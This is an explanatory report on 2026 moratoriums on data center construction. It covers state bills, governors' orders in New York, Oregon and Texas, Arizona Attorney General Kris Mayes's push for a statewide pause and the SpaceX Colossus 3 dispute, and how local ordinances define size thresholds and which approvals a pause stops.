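The table below starts from the Rockefeller Institute's June 8 list and adds outcomes from MultiState and Commercial Property Executive. "Introduced" is the last step reported for a bill, which may no longer be able to pass. The regular sessions in Georgia and Maryland ended in April, so only a special session could have revived their bills in 2026.

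| State and bill | Size threshold | Length of the pause | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1012 | None given | Until March 1, 2027 | Introduced |
| Georgia HB 1059 | None given | Until December 2028 | Introduced |
| Maine LD 307 | 20 MW | Until November 1, 2027 | Vetoed April 24; veto sustained |
| Maryland HB 120 | None given | Until lawmakers pass rules on pairing data centers with power plants | Introduced |
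| Michigan HB 5594 and 5595 | None given | Until April 2027 | Introduced |
| Minnesota HB 4888 and SB 4298 | 100 MW | Until utility regulators report, and at least July 2027 | Introduced |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | None given | One year | Failed |
| New York S10642 and A11560 | 20 MW | One year | Passed June 4; governor issued a narrower order instead |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 | 100 MW | Until November 2029 | Missed key deadlines |
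| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | 25 MW | Three years | Introduced |
| South Carolina H 5526 | 5 MW | Until lawmakers adopt an oversight framework | Introduced |
| South Dakota SB 232 | 50 MW | Until June 30, 2027 | Not passed; lawmakers chose SB 135 |
| Vermont S 205 | 100 MW | Until 2030 | Introduced |
| Virginia HB 1515 | 1 MW | Until the grid connects all waiting projects, or July 2028 | Effectively dead for 2026 |
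| Wisconsin SB 1061 and AB 1099 | 100 MW | Until developers meet set conditions | Introduced |

The state moratorium bills differ widely in scope. Virginia's would have covered all but the smallest data centers, while those in Oklahoma, Minnesota and Vermont would have covered only very large ones. Wisconsin's would prohibit operating a data center until certain conditions are met, so it could also affect existing ones.

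### Maine's vetoed bill

Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium. LD 307 would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. It would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go and report by February 1, 2027, leaving lawmakers nine months to act before the pause ended.

Governor Janet Mills agreed that a moratorium was appropriate, given the effects of huge data centers on electric rates and the environment in other states. She vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026 because it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town that lost its paper mill in 2023. Her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026) describes a $550 million data center on the mill site that the town had worked on for two years. The project was already under contract and had several permits. Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction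 jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to avoid many of the harms cited in the bill by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked her for an exemption.

Legislators had debated an exemption process for projects in Jay and Sanford, but the final bill left it out, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, called Governor Mills's veto "simply wrong". The legislature sustained it the following week. On the same day, Mills signed an executive order creating a study council (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*).

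Maine therefore got the study without the pause. Jay had a strong case for an exemption because its project was well advanced and the community wanted it. But exempting Jay would have made it harder to refuse Sanford, and a pause that exempts every project with local support would stop only projects that towns could already refuse themselves.

### New York's executive order

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act would have paused state permits for data centers of more than 20 MW for one year, down from the three years its sponsors originally asked for. The Rockefeller Institute says the bill's study was due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, so the pause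 would have ended at least six months before the study was released.

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62, an instruction to state agencies, rather than signing the bill into law. The order covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold any discretionary permit to build or expand one, meaning a permit that officials may refuse on their own judgment (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). The hold applies to incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. This suggests that a developer whose application was already complete can still get a decision.

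According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, the order does not affect projects that have started construction, renewals and changes of existing permits, or any other state, local or federal approvals. A town board can still approve a site plan during the pause, and the developer can still negotiate for power. But the developer cannot get a new state environmental permit, which a data center with many backup generators will probably need.

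Five projects that the Rockefeller Institute described in June, from 180 MW in Albany to 635 MW near Massena, are all well above the 50 MW threshold. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to the state's grid in May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts that arrived in 2025.

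During the pause, the Department of Public Service is preparing a statewide study of how data centers affect energy, water and air. Other agencies are writing guidance to help towns negotiate benefits from developers. The New York Governor's Office press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of "up to one year", which would end by July 14, 2027. Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a pause that lasts until the state finalizes its standards, which is expected to take a year. Under that description, the pause could run past July 14, 2027 if the standards came late.

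WilmerHale suggests that Hochul's choice of a narrower order may reflect doubts about the concerns behind the bill or about how best to regulate. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that she was still negotiating over broader legislation. Both could be true, and an executive order suits an undecided governor because she can change or withdraw it without another vote.

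### Oregon and Texas act through regulators

Oregon became the second state with a broad pause in October. Governor Tina Kotek had started with state land. On September 8, she halted until July 1, 2027 unapproved requests by data center projects to buy, lease or cross that land (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). The order did not stop developers from building on private land.

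On October 9 Kotek told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. They must also stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits to accommodate these data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) explains that most hyperscale projects cannot be built without these permits on public or private land. Kotek wanted time to study an advisory committee's recommendations before the legislature meets in 2027. Amazon, which has more than a dozen hyperscale data centers in eastern Oregon, objected that she had acted abruptly and without consulting affected workers, businesses and towns.

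One of those towns, Umatilla, threatened to fight the pause. It has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. Its city manager said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk, and five of the six council members voted to declare a state of emergency. Their resolution authorizes the manager to seek "administrative and judicial remedies". Heatmap News knew of no earlier case of a city threatening legal action over a statewide pause (*A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026). City staff told the council that the city's budget reserves were healthy, so the declaration was based on fear of losing future revenue.

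*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, from the trade publication DCD, calls the Oregon step a de facto moratorium, although it has a written order and an end date. DCD also reported on October 15 that a Virginia senator had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, months after Virginia's earlier bill died.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT, which runs most of the state's electric grid. Three days later his office described the order as a pause on all pending connection requests until each project passes the audit, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The requests totaled about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and Abbott said about 90 percent of that was for data centers. In response, ERCOT delayed its study of the first group of projects,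 Utility Dive reported.

A grid pause can stop a large project and requires no zoning power, but other agencies can still issue permits, which probably explains some of the permitting that continued in Texas after Abbott's order. A grid pause may also matter less to a developer who plans to generate power on site. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the chair of Texas's utility commission asked the legislature in July for more authority over the data center industry.

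Utilities can also stop connecting customers, usually with oversight from state regulators. The AI Now Institute cites a moratorium on new data center connections to AEP Ohio's grid that lasted until July 2025. State regulators also set electric rates, so they can charge data centers for grid upgrades without ordering a pause.

Most governors have not ordered a pause. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) found in August that they were hesitant to follow New York even though most states had at least one local moratorium. Illinois and Ohio suspended new tax incentives for data centers, according to ENR's *Ill. Governor Pauses Data Center Incentives as NY Lawmakers Pass One-Year Moratorium*. The suspensions make building there more expensive but still legal. In *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, Willis and Wintrode (2026) reported that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland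 proposed new rules in September but not a pause. In Arizona, it was the attorney general who called for a statewide pause.

### Congress and the president

Congress could pause data center construction nationwide. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical House bill on June 24. The bills would cover data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

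The bill had gained little support by late July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Members of both parties worried about falling behind China. Still, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had called for a national moratorium, and Republican Representative Nancy Mace supported one in her state, South Carolina.

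President Trump wants more data centers. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, aims to speed up federal permits, but it does not give a developer local zoning approval or a state permit. Trump condemned New York's moratorium the day after Hochul announced it and called her motives political (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). On August 31 he wrote that communities that turn data centers away would end up "backwards and poor".

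Trump has also tried to answer the complaints about cost. Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* in July that Trump planned to announce that 23 governors had signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge is meant to keep households from paying for data centers, and it does not change state or local powers.

Preemption, in which a higher level of government takes a decision away from a lower one, would change those powers. Congress has preempted local zoning before. Reason magazine cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which limited the grounds on which towns could refuse cell phone towers. A similar law for data centers would need votes from members of Congress whose constituents oppose the centers.

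Some supporters of data centers think the president can override state moratoriums without a new law. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argued on November 10 that Trump already had the legal tools to do this and should use them quickly, which implies that he had not yet done so. A president's order directs federal agencies and does not by itself cancel a town's ordinance, so any attempt to override one would need to rest on an existing federal law. States would probably challenge it in court.

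The AI Now Institute, which supports a national pause, wants any federal law to state that it does not prevent stricter state and local rules. Without such a clause, a bill that began as a moratorium could leave towns with less power than they have now.

### Local or state decisions

The case for letting states decide is that a data center's effects cross local borders. A new data center can raise bills for every customer of the same utility, including people in towns that refused it. Developers can also move their projects. AI Now Institute cites one that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it could still affect the air in Memphis. This example gives only limited support for a statewide pause, because a pause in Tennessee would not have stopped the move either.

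The case for local decisions is that towns want different things, and a statewide pause makes the choice for all of them. Jay and Umatilla saw data centers as a source of jobs and tax revenue, while many other towns have voted against them by wide margins. Industry groups also dislike state pauses, but their concern is lost investment, as Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Commercial Property Executive.

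Which level of government is best suited to order a pause depends on the harm. Noise and the loss of farmland mostly affect people near the site, and a town can deal with them through zoning. Higher electric bills and strain on the grid affect a much wider area, so residents of a town that pauses construction can still pay for a data center in the next county through their electric bills.

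## Arizona's attorney general asks for a statewide pause

On August 31, 2026, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the legislature and Governor Katie Hobbs, a fellow Democrat, to halt approvals of new data centers until the state has a plan for managing the industry's growth. Mayes was the first statewide elected official in Arizona to call for a moratorium, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build?* (2026). Arizona still had no pause in early December, but Democrats had won control of the legislature, and Mayes had promised to help draft a bill for January.

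*Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, asks for a pause on approving and building new data centers, "particularly hyperscale AI projects". It gives no size threshold, no end date and no list of what the plan must contain. It also leaves open whether the pause would stop construction of projects that have already been approved.

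### What Mayes can do without a new law

Arizona's attorney general cannot order a pause. Cities and counties control land use, and the elected Arizona Corporation Commission regulates private electric utilities. ABC15's *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers* reported that the legislature would have to act, and it was not due back until January. Unless Hobbs called a special session, a pause was at least four months away, even if every lawmaker agreed with Mayes.

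The attorney general has some power over individual projects. Mayes can take part in utility cases, and in January she asked the Corporation Commission to reconsider its approval of Tucson Electric Power's contract for Project Blue, near Tucson (Plautz, 2026, *Arizona AG escalates data center fight over power prices*). She later opposed rate increases that the state's utilities wanted. Her office can also sue to enforce Arizona's environmental, air quality and nuisance laws.

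Her best example of what this can achieve is the $11 million settlement her office reached in January with Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox, in southeastern Arizona. The money pays to replace neighbors' dried-up wells and to supply them with water in the meantime. Riverview also agreed to take 2,000 acres out of irrigated farming over 12 years.

But the neighbors' wells had already gone dry by then, and the settlement binds only one company. Mayes's nuisance suits over noise and heat from data centers have the same weakness. In *‘We don’t need 50 more data centers.’* (Colman, 2026), she acknowledged the limits of her power to block projects and said blanket policies would work better.

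### The reasons in the press release

Mayes gave several kinds of reasons for a pause, and they need different kinds of checking.

| Reason given | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A federal cut of almost 30 percent to Arizona's Colorado River supply | Official decision |
| Record electricity demand at Arizona utilities | Measurement |
| Temperatures up to four degrees Fahrenheit higher near data centers | Measurement, at the top of the range |
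| Cooling that can take tens or hundreds of millions of gallons of water a year | Range that applies to some data centers |
| Growth of more than 450 percent in data centers' water demand around Phoenix | Forecast that assumes every planned project is built |
| More strain on the grid and higher power bills | Forecast |
| Utility rate requests that data centers helped cause | Judgment about causes |
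| Arizona as possibly one of the states most exposed to harm | Judgment |
| A pause as "the only sane thing to do" | Judgment about policy |

The measurements and the river cut support her claim that Arizona is short of water and power, but they do not show how much a pause would help. That depends on how many planned data centers would otherwise be built and on what the state did during the pause. MacDonald-Evoy (2026) traced the water forecast to Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, in *Kris Mayes calls for no new AI data centers*.

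Mayes also objected that developers had failed to consult communities and were building power plants in or near residential neighborhoods. A pause would give the state time to require consultation, but lawmakers could also require it without a pause.

### Hobbs, her opponent and the Chamber of Commerce

Hobbs rejected the idea three days later. "I don't think a statewide moratorium is the answer," she said at a press conference covered in Orion Investment Real Estate's *Gov. Hobbs won’t pause Arizona data center development* (2026). She said data centers make sense in some places and are an important part of Arizona's high-tech economy, as long as they pay for themselves and don't raise other people's utility bills. Her spokesman said she wanted to end the state's data center tax credit permanently and make data centers pay their fair share for water.

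Hobbs had already taken this position in December 2025, after Chandler's city council rejected a data center. She noted that some Arizona communities want data centers and that the property taxes help growing cities (ABC15's *Gov. Katie Hobbs says Arizona should rethink state incentives for data centers*). She and Mayes share many worries about water and power, but they disagree about whether the state should stop cities that want data centers from approving them while the state works on those problems.

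Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor, did not support a pause either. His running mate, Sine Kerr, said the decision should stay with local communities. Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego, a Democrat, also opposed going as far as Mayes. But in a Noble Predictive Insights poll, 57 percent of registered voters opposed new large data centers. Majorities in both parties supported limiting them, though not necessarily through a moratorium.

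The Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry answered Mayes with an "Arizona Offline Pledge", which jokingly challenged opponents of data centers to give up social media, online banking and everything else that runs in the cloud. Courtney Coolidge, the chamber's executive vice president, said the aim was to start a serious conversation about infrastructure. The pledge is a better argument against closing data centers than against pausing new ones, since existing ones would keep running during a pause. Coolidge also said she did not expect the moratorium to happen, and that serious policy would probably come after the election.

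Mayes argued that Arizona could be a technology hub without building more data centers. She cited Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing's $265 billion complex in Phoenix as the kind of project that creates more jobs. Colman points out that the complex's chips may well end up in data centers. Arizona could make chips for data centers in other states without building more of its own, but the industry Mayes prefers would still depend on someone building them.

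### Glendale and Yuma County

The call gave hope to opponents of Project Eagle, a plan to build three data centers of about 330,000 square feet each and an on-site power plant near Glendale. On August 25, the city council had discussed annexing the land. April Butler, who lives nearby and opposes the project, told ABC15 she felt "a lot of relief" when she heard about Mayes's announcement. She worries about water, heat and the nearby Air Force base, and believes the project bypassed the public.

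A pause might not help her. Councilmember Lauren Tolmachoff said the developer already had a property right to build under its county approvals, whether or not Glendale annexed the site. If Tolmachoff is right, a law that stopped only new approvals might not stop the data centers. Councilmember Lupe Conchas opposed the project but acknowledged a fiscal impact of $14.4 million.

Vargas (2026) reported in *Reaction to Arizona attorney general's call for statewide pause* that locals in Yuma County, on the California border, were sharing their views. The article quoted none of them, so it provides no evidence of support or opposition there.

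### The Ahwatukee data center

When Mayes called for the pause, she also announced a town hall about a data center that Menlo Digital is building in Ahwatukee, a part of Phoenix. The 38-acre campus will have five buildings totaling a million square feet and 257 MW of power, enough for nearly 58,000 homes, according to ABC15's *Ahwatukee neighbors calling for stronger regulations on data center under construction*.

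Since 1996, the site has had commerce park zoning, which allows offices and light industry. Phoenix's zoning code did not mention data centers until 2025, and the city had treated them like offices. That year, the city adopted stricter rules, with more planning requirements and larger setbacks from neighboring land. The new rules do not apply to Menlo because it received preliminary approvals in 2024.

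Craig Evans, who chairs the Ahwatukee Community Alliance and lives a few hundred feet away, described lights and noise at 3:30 in the morning during construction. He said no one had consulted the people who would have to live with the results. City staff said they could not yet give definitive answers about the neighbors' concerns because the data center was not built and reviews were not finished. Menlo plans to use air cooling, which saves water, but Mayes warns in her press release that air-cooled data centers can heat nearby neighborhoods.

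On October 14, dozens of Phoenix-area residents took their concerns to Mayes at a town hall. *'A very serious health concern'* (Beck, 2026) places the event in Mesa, although Mayes had announced it for Ahwatukee. The town hall did not stop construction. Menlo expected to finish the substation by the end of the year and the data hall in early 2027, probably before any new state law could take effect.

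Some neighbors instead filed an $11 million notice of claim against Phoenix on November 20, a step Arizona requires before suing a city. They accuse the city of fast-tracking permits (Webb, *Homeowners accuse Phoenix of "backroom deals" in $11 million data center claim*, 2026). They want $1 million for two households' lost property value and $10 million for nuisance, and have 180 days to sue (Focal News, *Ahwatukee Residents File $11 Million Claim to Halt Menlo Digital Data Center*, 2026). Anthony Ramirez, a resident and one of the attorneys, said the group was not against technology, only against a data center "right across the street from homes".

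### The November election

Data centers were also an issue in Mayes's own campaign. In September, Beck (2026) described them in *How should Arizona handle data centers?* as another subject that deeply divided Mayes from her Republican opponent, Senate President Warren Petersen. At the time, a pause had little chance in the legislature. Republican House leaders had backed legislation, which Hobbs vetoed, to keep counties from regulating data centers and to allow small nuclear reactors beside them.

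On November 3 Mayes won reelection, and Democrats won both chambers of the legislature while keeping the governor's office. They had not controlled the state House since the 1960s. In *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona's new Democratic trifecta*, Priest (2026) credits the backlash against data centers with helping them, though Democrats also gained seats in most other states. Priest also expects data center regulation to cause friction among the winning Democrats.

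Voters also elected two Democrats, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, to the five-member Corporation Commission, which reviews many data centers' electricity contracts and had been entirely Republican. Neither had joined Mayes's call for a moratorium by early September, but both had promised strict rules to protect water supplies and household power bills.

### The fight over SpaceX's Colossus 3

After the election, Mayes turned to Colossus 3, a data center that SpaceX wants to build near Willcox, in Cochise County. It would draw about 6 gigawatts, equal to nearly 20 percent of Arizona's generating capacity, according to Focal News' *Mayes Urges Cochise County to Hold Off on SpaceX Data Center Vote* (2026). That is more than 20 times the power of the Ahwatukee campus. SpaceX puts its investment at more than $50 billion.

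The county's Planning and Zoning Commission planned a December 9 vote on the permit the project needs. On November 19, Mayes wrote to the commission, asking it to wait until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews, and scheduled a town hall in the county (Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Cochise County to Delay Vote*). She raised questions about power, water and fire safety.

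SpaceX asked the commission to keep the Dec. 9 hearing date, arguing that a delay would only push back the later reviews (De Leon, 2026, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*). The company still needs county permits to clear land and put up buildings, state approvals for dust and stormwater, and the Corporation Commission's approval of its power agreement. SpaceX offered to accept conditions on the permit instead of a delay. It would pay for emergency planning and an independent traffic review, and it supported making its water commitments enforceable for the life of the campus.

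De Leon compared the company's public claims with its application and found that several left something out:

- SpaceX said there would be "no industrial water use". The application estimates 7 to 10 acre-feet a year (roughly 2 to 3 million gallons), but this excludes the 3 to 6 million gallons needed to fill the cooling system once, as well as water for construction and for generating the electricity.
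- SpaceX said household electric rates might fall by up to 40 percent. The application gives a range of 10 to 40 percent, and the local electric cooperative wrote that the benefits "are not guaranteed".
- SpaceX said there would be no gas plant. The campus would take its power from the grid, but each computing building would have about 10 MW of gas-fired backup generators.

The county's three supervisors took SpaceX's side on the timing. They were already fighting Mayes over her role in an abandoned plan for an aluminum recycling plant in Benson, and had authorized a lawsuit to obtain her office's records. *Cochise County supervisor blasts AG Mayes over SpaceX concerns* (Cree, 2026) reports that the board's chairman, Frank Antenori, had sharply criticized her concerns about the SpaceX proposal. On December 1 the supervisors voted 3–0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight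 than a letter from any private citizen outside the county.

*Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (De Leon, 2026) describes the supervisors' letter, in which they wrote that state law gives land-use decisions to counties and that Mayes had cited no legal authority. They noted that she had lost Cochise County by more than 10 percentage points, and that a delay could hurt workers who might get some of the 5,500 construction jobs or 1,000 permanent jobs the developer predicts. They also asked whether she wanted the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first. Mayes had cited the unfinished reviews as her reason, but a long enough delay could have had that result.

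### The December 3 town hall

Nearly 300 people came to the town hall at Cochise Elementary School, according to Mendoza (2026) in *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center*. More than 40 spoke, and most opposed the project. Opponents worried about their wells, traffic, noise and the sandhill cranes that winter on a nearby dry lakebed. Among the supporters, a man from Willcox said that opposing the data center would make him a hypocrite because he uses his phone every day, and a woman said she trusted the electric cooperatives and the supervisors.

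Mayes told the audience that lawmakers would see a moratorium proposal in the coming session and that her office would help draft it (De Leon, 2026, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*). She said she was not "flatly opposed to data centers". Her office counted more than 180 data centers running, under construction or planned in Arizona, not counting Colossus 3.

Mayes and the supervisors disagreed less about the law than their letters suggested. When a man said that counties decide what gets built where, she agreed but added that the state still enforces all its other laws. Earlier that day she had said on the radio that the county had the right to grant an initial approval. Some residents wanted her to do more. One asked her to seek a court order against the vote, but she did not say whether she would.

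Mayes and the supervisors disagreed mainly about when to get answers. The supervisors see the county permit as the first step before expert reviews, which Antenori said would take months. Mayes wanted answers before the permit because she did not believe any of SpaceX's promises were in a binding agreement. She cited Colossus 1, a Memphis data center run by one of Elon Musk's companies. Mayes said the company promised to use power from the local utility but installed refurbished jet engines when it didn't want to wait.

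SpaceX told De Leon that Colossus 3 would have no gas turbines and no on-site power plant. With up to nine buildings, the backup generators it describes would supply about 90 MW, too little to run a 6-gigawatt campus. But that does not answer Mayes's concern that a company can change its plans if nothing binds it to them.

The commission could address much of that concern without a delay by writing SpaceX's promises into the permit as conditions. This would work only if the wording is specific and residents can see it before the vote. SpaceX's letter referred readers to "Section 8" for the conditions, but Section 8 of the version it posted online was about jobs. Conditions would not settle questions that depend on unfinished studies, such as whether the grid can serve the whole campus.

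The commission's decision is final unless someone appeals it to the Board of Supervisors, whose members had already opposed waiting.

### What it would take for a pause to become law

As of early December, Mayes's campaign had not stopped any of these projects, but it had drawn out some information. The Cochise County application does not mention SpaceX, but after Mayes's letter to the county, SpaceX confirmed in writing that it owned the company behind the application. Two electric cooperatives also sent the county written answers to her concerns. SpaceX might have disclosed its role anyway, but residents had this information before the hearing.

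For a pause to become law, both chambers would have to pass a bill and Hobbs would have to sign it. Mayes said she hoped the governor would, but Hobbs had rejected the idea in September. Even Maine's governor, who supported a pause in principle, vetoed one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would probably require Republican votes.

Hobbs might accept a narrower bill that pauses only the largest projects or lets willing towns opt out, since her main objection is that some communities want data centers. Mayes has also proposed letting residents of each community vote on data centers, which would need a new state law too. Based on votes elsewhere in 2026, developers would probably lose most of these votes.

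Federal policy is probably not the main obstacle to a statewide pause. President Trump's December 2025 order on AI left Arizona's authority over data center infrastructure in place, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona’s Data Center Boom* (2026).

Timing is a bigger problem because most new Arizona laws take effect about three months after the legislative session ends. An emergency law takes effect at once but needs two-thirds of each chamber. A bill that passes by a simple majority would give developers months to file applications or win approvals before the pause begins. A similar rush happened when the state decided to suspend its data center tax breaks in 2026, and the agency in charge received a flood of applications before the deadline, according to KJZZ's *Agency received flood of applications ahead of pause* (2026). To prevent another, lawmakers would have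 to apply the bill retroactively to projects filed or approved after a set date, which would make lawsuits from developers more likely.

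## Setting the scope and length of a pause, in Mount Pleasant and elsewhere

A council writing a moratorium ordinance has to decide how large a data center must be for the pause to apply and when the pause will end, which Kris Mayes could leave open when she called for a pause in Arizona. The council must also define a data center, list the approvals it will suspend, decide how to extend the pause and state its reasons. A mistake can allow the project that worried residents or stop a clinic from adding a server room.

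### Mount Pleasant's 120-day proposal

Mount Pleasant, a suburb of Charleston, South Carolina, had no zoning rules written for data centers. Its existing guidelines could still allow some of them in light industrial and economic development districts without further public input, according to Charleston City Paper. Thomae (2026), in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, found North Carolina towns pausing data center development for the same reason.

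Mount Pleasant's planning commission had recommended a 120-day pause by August 31, 2026 (WTMA, *Mt. Pleasant Planning Commission recommends 120 day data center moratorium*, 2026). Staff would use the time to study environmental effects and decide what restrictions, if any, the town needed. The town council took up the proposal for first reading on September 8.

South Carolina towns must pass an ordinance at two readings, so a first vote would not have put Mount Pleasant's moratorium into force. On October 5 the moratorium was still advancing, and the town's Planning Committee was about to discuss data centers again, according to WTMA's *Mount Pleasant committee revisits data center issues as moratorium advances* (2026).

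### Sparing the office server room

Mount Pleasant wanted to avoid restricting smaller data facilities that belong to ordinary businesses. But City Paper describes the pause as covering "data center-related requests" and mentions no size threshold. If the ordinance had no narrower definition, a bank that wanted a room for its own servers might also have had to wait 120 days. Permit staff apply the definition in the ordinance, so any exemption for smaller facilities needs to be in the ordinance.

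A definition of "data center" can easily be too broad, as Charlotte, North Carolina, shows. City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) uses the term for everything from an office's computer closet to a hyperscale building on its own site. The city's zoning code is narrower, referring to a facility that houses computer systems and is accessed only by employees, but someone could argue that a locked server room fits that description.

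The local nonprofit Sustain Charlotte suggested a better test in *Charlotte needs time to get data center policy right*. The pause would cover only sites where storing and processing data is the primary use of the land, so hospitals, universities, factories and offices could keep installing the computers they need for their own work.

Under the primary-use test, a company could build a very large computing hall next to a factory and call it secondary. A size limit helps prevent this. A bill in the South Carolina General Assembly combines the two, defining a data center as a facility whose primary services are storing, managing and processing data, with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling. Mount Pleasant's pause could apply the primary-use test to smaller facilities and also cover any computing hall above a higher size limit, whatever else is on the site.

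The definition of a data center used for the pause may carry over into the permanent rules, which also need one. A guide by the Central Pines Regional Council (2026), which advises local governments in North Carolina, repeats the Urban Land Institute's recommendation to treat data centers as a distinct industrial use. A local government that does this can set standards for data centers without changing the rules for warehouses or offices.

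### One building under three thresholds

Local governments usually measure a data center's size by its electricity demand or floor area. Montgomery County, Maryland, set its threshold at 25 MW, and Lakeland, Florida, chose 50 MW, the same as New York's statewide order. The pause that Mattoon, Illinois, adopted on September 1 applies to new data centers with more than 21,780 square feet of floor area, or half an acre, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

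Suppose a developer proposes a 120,000-square-foot data center that draws 250 watts per square foot, or 30 MW in total. That power density is near the low end of Bommarito's range for hyperscale data centers, 200 to 400 watts per square foot. The table uses the same range to convert thresholds in square feet to megawatts, and vice versa.

| Place | Threshold | Rough equivalent | 120,000 sq ft, 30 MW building |
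|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 25 MW | 62,500 to 125,000 sq ft | Paused |
| Lakeland, Florida | 50 MW | 125,000 to 250,000 sq ft | Not paused |
| Mattoon, Illinois | More than 21,780 sq ft | 4 to 9 MW | Paused |

If the developer filled the same building with equipment that drew only 18 MW, Montgomery County would no longer pause the project, but Mattoon still would.

A megawatt threshold fits concerns about the electric grid and is a reasonable guide to how much cooling and backup power a site needs. But it depends on the developer's own forecast, and a developer can stay under the threshold by asking for 24 MW now and more later, or by splitting a campus into several smaller applications. Montgomery's definition covers groups of facilities as well as single ones (Modrich, 2026, *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development*), which makes splitting harder.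 An ordinance can also count the full capacity a developer plans for a site.

Floor area is easier to check because it appears on the site plan, but it is a poor guide to electricity use, and a low limit will cover modest buildings. Mattoon acknowledged that its limit was small compared with many hyperscale projects. Groton, Connecticut, set a much lower limit, pausing data centers above 5,000 square feet for one year, according to the AI Now Institute. The town later permanently banned those above 12,500 square feet.

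A size threshold also has to cover additions. Durham County, North Carolina, paused both new data centers and expansions of existing ones beyond 100,000 total square feet (Jones, 2026, *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*). Without the word "total", an operator could stay under the limit by adding 90,000 square feet at a time.

The best threshold depends on which harm the council is worried about. If a town is concerned about noise next to homes, a 50 MW threshold would miss many noisy buildings. A county worried mainly about the grid has little reason to stop a half-acre building that draws 5 MW.

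### Which approvals stop

A pause can stop the government from accepting applications, reviewing them, approving them, or all three. If it stops only approvals, developers can keep filing, and the council may face many finished applications when the pause ends. A county ordinance in a July 2026 agenda posted by WWALS (2026), a river conservation group, covers the "acceptance, review, processing or approval" of applications, including those already filed.

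The ordinance must also cover the right permits. York County, South Carolina, stopped accepting site plans for new data centers and stopped granting them any land use approvals, including conditional use permits and special exceptions (Hyslip, 2026, *York County Council approves nine month data center moratorium*). Warner Robins, Georgia, also included building permits and business licenses in its moratorium (HHJ Online, *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months*). Covering these can matter when a data center moves into an existing building and needs no rezoning.

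In Savannah, Georgia, the city's *Temporary Moratorium on Development or Conversion Activity Related to Large-Scale Data Centers* covers data centers of 10 MW or more. It also prohibits turning warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet into data centers. The conversion ban means the city does not have to rely on a developer's power estimate when a very large warehouse changes use.

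Clarendon County, South Carolina, adopted a six-month pause on data centers and battery storage, but environmental advocates wanted the county to close a loophole and be more transparent, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon but say gaps* (2026). One gap they may have had in mind involves Project 59, a proposed 18 MW data center in an empty building in the county's industrial park.

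The building planned for a data center in Clarendon County belongs to an electric cooperative rather than the county, and the data center company signed a contract for it before any moratorium was in place. In the county's *Potential Data Center* (2026), officials told residents that the county therefore had no legal basis to stop the project. The site needed no new public road, water or sewer extensions, and the City of Manning had already approved the water capacity. A freeze on county land use approvals may have little effect on such a project, because the developer needs few of them.

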